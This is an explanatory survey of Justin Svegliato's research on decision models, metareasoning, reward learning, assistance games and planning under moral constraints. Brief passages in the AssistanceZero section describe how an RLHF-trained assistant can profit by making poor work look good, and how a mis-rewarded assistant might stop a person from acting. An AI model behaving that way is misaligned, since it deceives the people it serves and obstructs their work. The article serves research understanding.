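# Justin Svegliato's work on ethically compliant autonomous systems and metareasoning

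## Svegliato's career, safety aims and the decision models behind the work

Justin Svegliato is a computer scientist who works on planning and decision making in autonomous systems, machines such as self-driving cars or planetary rovers that choose their own actions to complete a task. His publications follow two main lines. One imposes a stated moral requirement on a planning system as a hard constraint, so that the system looks for the best plan only among those the requirement permits. The other is metareasoning, which lets a system monitor and adjust its own reasoning, for example by deciding when more planning is no longer worth the time or when to call a person for help.

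Svegliato studied computer science and philosophy at Marist College and then took a PhD at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in Shlomo Zilberstein's Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab. His dissertation on metareasoning, which he defended in October 2021, develops ways to monitor and control an agent's planning and execution. It addresses when to interrupt a planning algorithm that could go on improving its answer, and how to recover from situations that the main plan does not cover while keeping the machine operating safely.

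In November 2021 he became a postdoctoral fellow under Stuart Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, and he became a research scientist there in August 2023. He joined Microsoft as a senior research scientist in July 2024. CHAI's *Our People* page still lists him as a research scientist, and *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) gives a Berkeley address for him.

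### Decision processes, policies and beliefs

Most of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. At each step the system is in some state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. It receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$. That probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with probabilities. The value of a policy in a state is the total reward that the system can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. For a policy that picks one action per state,

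$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest value.

Suppose a car is at a junction and each minute of travel gives a reward of $-1$. The trip ends at the destination, so $\gamma$ can be 1. Side streets take 8 minutes. The highway takes 5, but with probability 0.2 the car then gets stuck in a jam. It can then turn off, which takes another 12 minutes, or wait. Each wait lasts 5 minutes, after which the car has a 0.5 chance of reaching its destination. The value of waiting is $V = -5 + 0.5V$, so $V = -10$, which is better than $-12$ for turning off. The value of taking the highway is then $-5 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -7$, compared with $-8$ for the side streets. The best policy is to take the highway and wait if there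 is a jam.

In an MDP the system always knows its state. Real cars often do not. Say that the jam has either formed or not by the time the car reaches the junction, and that the car's sensors do not reach that far. The problem is now a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the system keeps a probability distribution over states, its belief $b$. After taking action $a$ and receiving an observation $o$, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

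$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s),$$

where $O$ is the probability of that observation in the new state.

The car initially believes there is a 0.2 probability of a jam. If it receives a report of a jam from a source that is right nine times in ten, that probability rises to $0.18/0.26$, or about 0.69. The highway is then worth about $-11.9$, so the car should take the side streets. If the report is of a clear road instead, the probability falls to about 0.03 and the highway is worth about $-5.3$. Averaged over both possible reports, the expected value is roughly $-6$, compared with $-7$ without a report, so the report is worth about one minute of travel. If waiting for it would take longer than that, the car should leave without it.

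### Metareasoning

Planning also uses time and battery power, and the world keeps changing while a system works out a better plan. A car with a truck backing towards it should get out of the way first and plan its route afterwards. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a Mars rover that has to decide what to do while a sandstorm approaches. A system avoids this problem only if it can do all its planning before it starts.

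Metareasoning treats the choice of how long to compute, and what to compute, as a decision in its own right. Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the standard account around 1991. In its simplest form, a computation $c$ is worth the improvement it brings to the system's next action, minus its cost:

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a_c) - U(a_0)\big] - \text{cost}(c).$$

Here $a_0$ is the action the system would take now, $a_c$ the action it would take after the computation, and $U$ the expected value of an action. If the car would stay on the highway even after ten more seconds of planning, those seconds have no value, even if they improve its estimate of the travel time. Calculating this quantity exactly can take more computation than the planning it is meant to regulate, so practical methods approximate it.

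Zilberstein approached the same problem through system design. According to UMass Amherst's faculty profile *Shlomo Zilberstein*, he asks what it means for an agent to be rational when it lacks the knowledge or computing power to derive the best action. His answer relies on a second level of control that weighs the resources that deciding uses and sets the amount of deliberation accordingly. Svegliato trained with one founder of the field and then worked for another. The field is still active. The planner in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024), which can start to act before it has a complete plan, extends an earlier planner built on Russell and Wefald's approach.

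### The link to AI safety

Svegliato has described his goal as building "safe, intelligent agents" that make decisions in the open world, outside the controlled conditions their designers prepared them for. CHAI adds that the systems should run for long periods in an "efficient, reliable, and ethical way". In keeping with these aims, he presented an early paper on ethically compliant autonomous systems at a 2020 workshop on AI safety. CHAI announced an oral presentation of *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) at another, and he helped to organise CHAI's own safety workshops in 2023 and 2024. Zilberstein's group at UMass Amherst lists the prize-winning 2021 paper on moral constraints under "Human Compatible AI" on its research page.

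CHAI has a broader objective, which Russell (2023) describes in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* as turning AI research in general towards "provably beneficial systems". On this view, a system's makers must be able to prove that it will work in both expected and unexpected situations, not just that it seems to work. Russell doubts that anyone can do this for large neural networks, because nobody knows their principles of operation. Planning with an explicit model suits CHAI's programme because an engineer can check a policy against the model that produced it, though the check is less reliable if the model is inaccurate.

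Russell is also well known for warning that people could lose control of very capable AI. Svegliato has made few public statements about this risk, and his views can't be inferred from Russell's. The closest is the impact statement of *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper he wrote with several co-authors. It cites Russell's argument that assistance games, which the paper studies, could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI, and it expresses the hope that later work will explore their strengths and weaknesses. In most of Svegliato's other papers, "safe" means that a car or a rover should do no damage while carrying out its task.

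### Learning from several teachers

In the driving example, the reward was given. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down, and at Berkeley Svegliato worked on systems that learn it from people. The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the system to score well on that model. The comparisons come from many people, but developers typically treat them as if one person had made them all.

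Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, asked what a system gains by telling its teachers apart. They gave each teacher a rationality parameter $\beta$. The probability that a teacher prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j;\beta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(R(i)-R(j))\big)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the teacher answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows the teacher almost always picks the better item. A system can often learn more from a teacher who makes some mistakes than from a perfect one, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the gap in reward between the two items. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks the better item about 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and about 95% of the time when it is 3. A perfect teacher picks the better item every time in both cases, so the system can learn which item is better but not by how much.

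The algorithm keeps a belief over possible reward functions. Before each question, it calculates how much an answer from each teacher should reduce the belief's expected error, and it asks the teacher with the largest expected reduction. The authors proved that the belief converges on the true reward function given unlimited random questions, provided every $\beta$ is positive and finite. They then simulated a restaurant recommender with 21 teachers, whose $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4, and ran 100 trials of 100 questions each. This method beat always asking the most rational teacher, asking teachers at random, and always asking the teacher with $\beta = 1$. The system began with highly rational teachers to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to noisier ones to learn how much each feature mattered.

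The result depends on strong assumptions, most of which Barnett and colleagues list. The system knows each teacher's $\beta$ in advance, human error has no systematic bias, and all the teachers share one reward function. The last assumption matters most for any use with real people, because the system would count real differences in preference, such as two diners disagreeing about spicy food, as error.

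A longer study, which began as *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) and reached its journal version in May 2026, adds the cost of asking. At each step the system either picks an option and earns a reward that it cannot see, or asks a chosen teacher to compare two items. The authors call this a hidden utility bandit and convert it into a POMDP. The hidden state holds the worth $\mathcal{U}(i)$ of every item and the mix of items $\mathcal{D}^a$ that each option $a$ yields. This state never changes, so all the movement is in the belief. The reward is

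$$\mathcal{R}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \sum_i \mathcal{U}(i)\,\mathcal{D}^a(i) & \text{if } a \text{ is an option,} \\ -f^a & \text{if } a \text{ is a teacher with fee } f^a. \end{cases}$$

Asking a teacher a question is like checking the traffic report, because it brings no reward by itself and helps only if it leads to better choices later.

In one test, the system recommended conferences to a simulated student, with advice from three professors: one who answered at random, one who gave very noisy answers and one who was nearly always right. The researchers compared their method, Active Teacher Selection, with a baseline modelled on common RLHF practice, which gathers a fixed batch of answers, estimates the rewards once and then stops learning. Both found the best conference, but Active Teacher Selection asked fewer questions early on and earned more discounted reward over 20 problems. When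 the system could decide only when to ask, and the professor was picked at random, it typically failed to find the best conference.

A second experiment treated three kinds of COVID-19 test as the teachers, with costs based on US prices of $1.20 for a symptom survey, $42 for an antigen test and $62 for a PCR test. A baseline that assigned patients to vaccine options at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward on average than Active Teacher Selection, because it paid no testing fees. However, the baseline never learned which vaccine worked best, which was the point of the trial. Active Teacher Selection learned this using few tests.

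The method needs small problems like these because it divides the possible rewards into a finite grid. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* also points to a danger in the idea itself. If estimates of teachers' rationality track education or cultural background, the system will ask some groups less often and their views will drop out of what it learns. The authors estimated rationality from data, with a mean squared error of 0.061 in simulation, but the formula will score a teacher with unusual values as irrational.

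### AssistanceZero

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act side by side, whereas a system that learns from a teacher asks questions for a person to answer. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal that determines it, so the assistant has to infer that goal from what the person does. Under RLHF, an assistant can gain by making poor work look good, because its reward depends on a human's judgement. Assistance games are attractive for safety because they remove this incentive by tying the reward to the person's actual goal.

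Work on assistance games had been limited to toy problems because the assistant faces a very hard POMDP. Svegliato and his co-authors first presented *AssistanceZero* at a workshop in 2024 and published it in full at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. It tackles a much larger problem, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which the assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the person's blueprint.

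A standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced assistants that barely helped, probably because the shared reward was too noisy for them to learn both the goal and how to act. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped little, and the researchers warn that it could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself. This small change to the reward can therefore undo the incentive that makes assistance games attractive.

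AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman play in Go and chess by simulating possible sequences of moves. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from the history $h$ of play so far, alongside the usual estimates of good moves and of long-run value. The search scores a step by averaging over the predicted goals $\theta$:

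$$\hat{R}(h,a^{H},a^{R}) = \sum_{\theta} R(s,a^{H},a^{R};\theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h'),$$

where $a^H$ is the person's action, $a^R$ the assistant's, and $h'$ the history once both have acted. The prediction $\hat{p}$ serves as the belief. In Minecraft it gives, for every position, a probability for each type of block.

Training also needs a simulated person. Models that maximise reward built houses far faster than people do, and models that imitated recordings of five volunteers built too slowly because small errors accumulated. A model combining imitation and planning came close to the human pace, finishing 75% of the house after ten minutes, against 80% for real participants. The researchers used this model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants based on current practice. One predicts the builder's next actions, as code completion does, and the other starts the same way and then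 learns from examples of an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

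This is good evidence that assistance games can work well beyond toy problems. The evidence on safety is weaker. The comparison leaves out full RLHF, which the authors judged hard to apply in this setting, and the experiments measure help with building, not honesty. The claim about deception still rests on reasoning about how the reward is structured. The authors sketch how to extend the method to language models, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task is done, but the incentive would then hold only to the extent that the judge is hard to fool.

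Svegliato has also worked on language models, including datasets of hostile prompts designed to make a model ignore its instructions or safeguards. At Microsoft he co-wrote *MICE for CATs* (2025), which brings the concerns of metareasoning to language models that call software tools, where mistakes can have effects in the world. The method extracts a provisional answer from each intermediate layer of the network, measures how similar each one is to the final answer, and trains a classifier to turn those similarities into a probability that the call is right. The system can then weigh the risk of acting against the benefit. In tests with Llama 3 models, these probabilities were at least as well calibrated as those of rival methods, and using them to decide whether to make a call led to significantly better results.

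## Moral requirements as constraints on planning

A self-driving car whose reward depends only on travel time will drive fast past a school. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) leaves the reward unchanged and adds the moral requirement as a separate constraint. It gives two reasons for not adding a penalty to the reward instead. Small changes to a reward can cause large changes in behaviour, which are hard to predict because the planning model is complex. A reward that covers both travel time and danger to pedestrians also has to convert one into the other, although they may have no common measure. UMass lists the paper as the winner of a Distinguished Paper Award at the AI conference AAAI.

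### The definition

An ethically compliant autonomous system consists of a decision-making model, an ethical context and a moral principle. The model, usually an MDP, describes the task and has no moral content. The ethical context holds the information that a moral judgement needs, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle $\rho$ is a function that labels each policy moral or immoral. The system looks for the best policy among the moral ones:

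$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi).$$

The principle applies to the whole policy, not to one action at a time. Many earlier systems used an "ethical governor", a component that permits or blocks each action as it comes up. A governor might let a car turn into a street where every later option is bad, because the turn itself breaks no rule, whereas a constraint on the policy can exclude the turn.

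Morality in this sense usually costs something. The price of morality is the largest loss of task value in any state:

$$\psi = \max_{s}\,\big|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s)\big|,$$

where $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best moral policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy overall. If no policy satisfies the principle, the system is unrealizable. Its developers should then reconsider what they are building, and may change the model or the ethical context if that is safe.

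A two-page precursor, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020), uses the same definitions and has an engineer choose the decision-making model and an ethicist choose the ethical context. In its example, a robot crossing a library has duties to be quiet and to keep its distance from people. The robot takes a longer path, with a loss in value of 12.7, or 15.2%. Their open-source library, Morality.js, also separates the task from the ethics. In the example on npm's *morality* page, a developer describes a small grid world, lists three forbidden squares separately and passes both to a solver. The developer can switch to another ethical framework without changing the description of the task.

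### From a principle to a linear program

To find the best moral policy, the method describes policies by their occupancy measures. The occupancy $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum of occupancies, and a linear program can maximise it:

$$\max_{\mu} \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

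$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a'} \mu(s',a') = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a), \qquad \mu(s,a) \ge 0.$$

Here $d(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The equation requires the system to act in a state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total occupancy of $s$ gives the probability that the policy chooses $a$ in that state.

In this form, a moral requirement that is linear in $\mu$ becomes one more constraint, and standard solvers still find the optimum. Svegliato and colleagues show that any moral principle can be written as a constraint on $\mu$, but the constraint may be nonlinear, which makes the problem harder to solve. They offer three linear frameworks, each a much simplified version of an ethical theory.

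**Divine command theory** holds that an action is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. The framework has a set $F$ of forbidden states, and the policy must never risk entering one:

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and } f \in F.$$

A one-in-a-million chance of reaching a forbidden state is enough to exclude an action. If every available action carries some risk of reaching one, the system is unrealizable unless the designer leaves very small risks out of the model.

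**Prima facie duties**, a theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross, recognises several basic duties that can conflict. The framework gives a penalty $\phi(\delta,s)$ for neglecting duty $\delta$ in state $s$ and limits the expected total to a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{\delta \in \Delta_{s'}} \phi(\delta,s') \le \tau,$$

where $\Delta_{s'}$ is the set of duties neglected in $s'$. The paper's definition of the principle adds up penalties at full weight, whereas occupancies are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 10 after 100 steps counts as only about 3.7 in the constraint. The program can therefore accept a policy that the definition labels immoral.

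**Virtue ethics** judges an action by whether a virtuous person would do it. The framework takes a set of recorded trajectories from moral exemplars and allows an action in a state only if some exemplar took that action there. Otherwise $\mu(s,a)$ must be zero. This copies what the exemplars did but not their reasons. It also permits no action in a state that no exemplar visited, so the policy has to avoid such states.

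### A budget for speeding

Suppose a car can speed, which takes 60 seconds and carries a penalty of 10, or drive normally, which takes 80 seconds and carries no penalty. If the expected penalty can be at most 3, the car can speed with probability 0.3, since $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. The average trip then takes $0.3 \times 60 + 0.7 \times 80 = 74$ seconds. The fastest policy, always speeding, takes 60 seconds, so the price of morality is 14 seconds. Forbidding speeding raises this price to 20 seconds.

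If the penalty is instead put into the reward, at $w$ seconds per point, speeding counts as $60 + 10w$ seconds and normal driving as 80. The car always speeds if $w$ is below 2 and never speeds if $w$ is above 2. At exactly 2 the options tie, and the reward does not favour speeding on 30% of trips over any other share. Moving the weight from 1.9 to 2.1 reverses the car's behaviour, which illustrates the first objection.

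The objection is weaker when the weight is calculated. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an "ethical embedding" algorithm that finds a weight at which every optimal policy also does as well as possible on the moral objective. In the example, any weight above 2 works. A reward can therefore guarantee that the car never speeds, but it can't reliably keep the car within a budget.

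The second objection applies partly to budgets too. Each extra point of budget lets the car speed on another tenth of its trips and saves 2 seconds on average, so the budget implies an exchange rate of 2 seconds per point. The developer chooses how much wrongdoing to tolerate, and that choice determines the rate. The budget is often easier to defend in public than the rate, but it still trades wrongdoing for time.

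Mathematically, the duties framework is a constrained MDP, a long-established model that maximises expected reward while keeping an expected cost under a limit. The 2021 paper contributes a common definition that covers budgets, prohibitions and exemplars, and a way for developers to specify them separately from the task.

The example also raises the question of whether a car that speeds at random is acting morally. The framework labels its policy "moral", but "within tolerance" would be more accurate. On three trips in ten the car neglects a duty completely, and nothing distinguishes those trips from the other seven. For Ross, a duty gives way only to a weightier duty, and saving 20 seconds hardly counts as one. Capping total risk and spreading it evenly among pedestrians by lottery is a reasonable defence of the budget when no driver could avoid the risk, but this car could drive at normal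 speed. The program will also use the whole budget whenever doing so saves time, because the constraint doesn't reward staying below the limit.

A developer could require a policy without randomness, in which case this car would never speed. Finding the best such policy is generally much harder than solving a linear program. A developer could also combine frameworks, with a budget for minor faults and a ban on serious ones.

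### Driving simulations

Svegliato and colleagues tested the frameworks on three trips through a simulated city with streets, county roads and highways. Pedestrian traffic on each road was light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. The car could drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy.

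| Framework | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | No speeding, and slow in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Budget of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Budget of 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Budget of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars | Cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
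| Exemplars | Cautious, and avoiding certain places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The cautious exemplars add exactly as much travel time as the full list of forbidden states. They drive at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. The list also permits low speed in light traffic, but a car that minimizes travel time never chooses it. Both frameworks therefore produce the same driving, and the virtue ethics version is in effect another way to write the rule. Exemplars who also avoid highways and the areas around the school and college add the most time, nearly doubling the length of the second trip.

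With a budget of 9, the car drove the first road at normal or high speed, partly at random, and kept to the cautious pattern afterwards. The method therefore does produce lotteries like the one in the speeding example. The simulations confirm that the solver enforces the requirements the designer wrote and that stricter settings reduce task performance more. They do not measure injuries or near misses, so they can't show which setting is worth the lost performance.

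### The user study

The paper also reports a user study of whether the method helps developers. Seven experts in planning and robotics, who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics, each completed two programming tasks in random order. They changed the car's reward in one and set up the duties framework in the other. In both tasks, the car was allowed to speed in light traffic, or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once in expectation. It was never allowed to speed in heavy traffic.

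With the duties framework, every expert produced an optimal policy with exactly one expected violation. Most policies produced with the reward either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. The framework also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45 for the reward.

Seven people are too few for a precise estimate of the difference, although each tried both methods, which removes some of the variation between individuals. The choice of requirement matters more than the sample size. "At most once in expectation" limits an expected count, and the duties framework accepts limits of that form directly. A developer can set the penalty for each violation to 1 and the tolerance to 1. A penalty in the reward tends to produce either all the possible violations or none, so reaching exactly one in expectation takes laborious adjustment. The study shows that the framework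 is better for requirements of this form. A fairer comparison would include requirements that suit a reward, or vague ones such as "drive considerately", where the developer first has to decide what to count.

### Who chooses the ethics

Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their frameworks as simplifications that may miss the nuances of the theories, and they warn that the system can be no better than its model and ethical context. If the context covers pedestrians but not wildlife, it won't make the car slow down for a deer. They suggest documenting such gaps in the owner's manual. Someone also has to choose the theory, framework and settings, and the authors advise developers not to pick a framework just because it is easy to implement.

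Where stakeholders disagree, the authors suggest requiring the policy to satisfy several principles at once. Each principle can rule out policies that the others allow, so the more views a developer includes, the more likely it is that no policy remains. Researchers also lack agreement on what counts as harm. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, describe a "fractured landscape" in which different research communities have independently defined the harms of automated decisions and proposed remedies.

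### Moral communities

The three original frameworks do not model other agents' interests. A duty to stay in lane protects other motorists, but a designer who relies on it may forget cyclists. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) adds a moral community, the set of agents whose welfare counts, which developers must specify explicitly. The ethical context includes the possible states and a value function $V_i$ for each member $i$ that it covers.

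Some of the new principles also need to know how the system's actions affect the others. Let $\hat{V}_i(s)$ be member $i$'s expected value now and $\check{V}_i^{a}(s)$ the expected value after the system takes action $a$. A principle based on the Golden Rule limits the harm to each member separately:

$$\hat{V}_i(s) - \check{V}_i^{\pi(s)}(s) \le \tau \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } i.$$

Act utilitarianism looks at the total, and requires an action that comes within $\tau$ of the best available sum:

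$$\sum_i \check{V}_i^{\pi(s)}(s) \ge \max_a \sum_i \check{V}_i^{a}(s) - \tau.$$

A third principle draws on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose rules without knowing their own position. It requires the system's value to be within $\tau$ of another agent's, $|V^{\pi}(s) - V_i(s_i)| \le \tau$, whenever their situations match apart from the veiled features, such as which lane has right of way. This departs from Rawls's idea because the other agents' values are fixed in advance, so the system can satisfy the requirement by making itself worse off without helping anyone.

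The researchers compared the principles in a simulation where two lanes of cars merge into one. A car with right of way can let another in or drive on, and without a moral constraint it always drives on. Under act utilitarianism, it always gave way at tolerances below 1.8, sometimes gave way up to 3.8, and never did above that. Under the Golden Rule, it mixed giving way and driving on at tolerances below 0.48. Among policies without randomness, none satisfied the veil of ignorance at low tolerances, and at higher ones the car could always drive on, as it would without the constraint.

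Utilitarianism always has a solution, because some action always has the highest total utility. The authors see this partly as a drawback, because finding no solution makes developers ask whether to automate the task at all. When they added a risk of accidents, for example, the Golden Rule had no solution at tolerances below 0.5.

The most worrying result came from replacing the model of the car's effects on others with uniform guesses. Under both the Golden Rule and utilitarianism, the car could then drive on every time, even at zero tolerance. The constraint can't distinguish between the consequences of two actions if the model doesn't, so the system passes as moral only because its model lacks that information. Good models of other people take a lot of work, and the authors argue that building them requires discussions with the people affected. Computing was less of an obstacle in these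 small tests, where the program found policies in under a second with four members and about 100 states each.

### When the system can't see its state

A self-driving car can't always detect whether a child is standing behind a parked van. *Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems under Partial Observability*, by Qingyuan Lu, Svegliato, Nashed, Zilberstein and Russell, addresses this kind of uncertainty by moving the approach from MDPs to POMDPs. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists the paper under the 2024 robotics conference ICRA.

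When the car plans from a belief about its state, a strict ban may leave it unable to move if a forbidden state has any probability, so a designer needs to set a threshold for acceptable risk. A penalty budget adapts more easily because penalties can be weighted by probability. If the car assigns a 0.01 probability to a crowd and the penalty for driving fast through one is 10, the expected penalty is 0.1.

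However, budgets have their own drawback in this setting. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho and colleagues (2024) point out that a limit on expected cost can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal after the system has carried out the first part. Replanning along the way then often works badly. Their version adds limits that depend on what has happened so far. It always has an optimal policy without randomness, and it led to more desirable behaviour on benchmark problems. It would be a natural remedy for the car that decides at random whether to speed.

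### Other approaches to machine ethics

All of these methods need someone to write the ethics down. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman argued in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016) that fixed rules fail in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. According to the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), their approach treats the ethical principle as a hidden utility function that the system has to learn. This resembles Svegliato's later work at Berkeley on learning rewards from people. A learned principle can cover more cases, but an engineer can't check it line by line the way they can check a list of forbidden states.

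Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) keep the ethics explicit but represent moral values that a decision can promote or demote. That could give a system a reason to do good, which a constraint alone does not provide.

In 2025, other researchers addressed uncertainty about which moral theory is right. They built on hypothetical retrospection, which judges an action by how defensible it would look from each of its possible outcomes. For each outcome, the method constructs an argument for the action, which is unacceptable if the action passed up an ethically better result. The system chooses the action with the fewest unacceptable arguments across the theories. Unlike a set of joint constraints, this method still yields a choice when every option violates some theory, but it loses the guarantee that the system will never violate a particular requirement.

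The most practical rival approach enforces rules while the system is running. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule has a default and a ranked list of exceptions. For example, if a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead, and if the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. In 750 simulated cases, the enforcer always selected the action the rules required, with an average delay of 76.1 milliseconds.

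Staff can add or remove such rules without solving a new planning problem, and the enforcer can be attached to a robot whose planner is not an MDP. But the enforcer reacts to conditions as they arise, so it is short-sighted, like the ethical governor, unless the robot's own planner looks ahead. The expected answers in the test came from the same rules, so the perfect score shows only that the software applies them correctly. The authors acknowledge that an incomplete set of rules could still let the robot behave unethically.

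## Deciding when to stop planning and act

A moral constraint has no effect until the planner finds a policy that satisfies it, but a car can't wait at a junction indefinitely while its planner looks for the best one. One answer is an anytime algorithm, which improves its solution as it runs and returns the current version whenever the system interrupts it. Programs for route planning, scheduling and solving POMDPs can all work this way. Several of Svegliato's papers on metareasoning are about deciding when to interrupt the algorithm.

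### The cost of time

A time-dependent utility function $U(q,t)$ gives the worth of having a solution of quality $q$ at time $t$. Svegliato's experiments mostly use

$$U(q,t) = \alpha q - e^{\beta t}.$$

The first term is the value of the solution, and $\alpha$ sets how much quality matters. The second term is the cost of time, and $\beta$ sets how fast it grows. In the travelling-salesman problem, where the planner looks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, the ideal measure of quality is the length of the shortest tour divided by the length of the current one. Computing the shortest tour takes too long, so researchers use a lower bound on its length instead. For a robot's path, quality depends on the probability of hitting an obstacle.

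The best time to stop is when $U$ peaks. The system can't determine this time in advance because the rate at which the solution to this particular problem will improve is unknown.

The usual remedy was a performance profile, a model of how solution quality grows with time that developers compile beforehand from many solved problems. Eric Hansen and Zilberstein published the leading method of this kind in 2001. In its simplest form, the profile gives the probability $P(q' \mid q,t)$ that a solution of quality $q$ at time $t$ will have quality $q'$ one step later. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the last time step:

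$$V(q,t) = \max\Big\{U(q,t),\; \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q,t)\,V(q',t+\Delta t)\Big\}.$$

The system stops planning when acting now is worth at least as much as continuing to plan. If the profile is exact, no other stopping rule does better on average.

However, profiles take a lot of work to build. According to *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018), developers often have to solve more than a thousand problems to completion, which can take days or weeks if the problems are complex and may be infeasible if they are intractable. They have to start again whenever they change the algorithm, the type of problem or the machine. Profiles can also be unreliable, because they describe average performance, which may be a poor guide to the problem at hand, and because developers have to guess which problems the system will meet.

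### Predicting improvement on the current problem

The 2018 method needs no profile. It predicts how the algorithm will perform from its progress so far on the same problem. About every tenth of a second, a monitoring process does the following:

1. It reads the quality of the current solution and adds it to a record of all the qualities so far.
2. It fits a curve to the record by least squares. The curve has the form $\theta_1\, g(x+\theta_2)+\theta_3$, where $g$ is a function that flattens out, such as an arctangent or a logarithm.
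3. It extends the curve to the last time step under consideration, which gives a projected quality $p_{t'}$ for each later time $t'$.
4. It converts the projected qualities into utilities and compares them with the utility of stopping now. If it projects no gain, it interrupts the algorithm and the system acts on the current solution. Otherwise the algorithm continues until the next check.

Svegliato and his co-authors tried two versions of the last step. The one-step rule continues only if the next solution should be better than the current one after the cost of time:

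$$U(p_{t+\Delta t},\,t+\Delta t) - U(q,t) > 0.$$

The best-point rule compares the current solution with the best point anywhere on the projected curve:

$$\max_{t'}\,U(p_{t'},t') - U(q,t) > 0.$$

Take $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and suppose an algorithm makes no progress at first and then finds a much better solution.

| Step | Quality | Cost of time | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
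| 2 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 47.3 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 4.5 | 75.5 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 7.4 | 74.6 |

With a correct projection, the one-step rule stops at step 1 because step 2 would lower the utility by 1.1. The best-point rule continues to step 3, for a gain of about 27, and stops there because step 4 would be slightly worse. If each step improved the solution by less than the one before, both rules would stop at the same point, because once one step was not worth taking, no later step would be.

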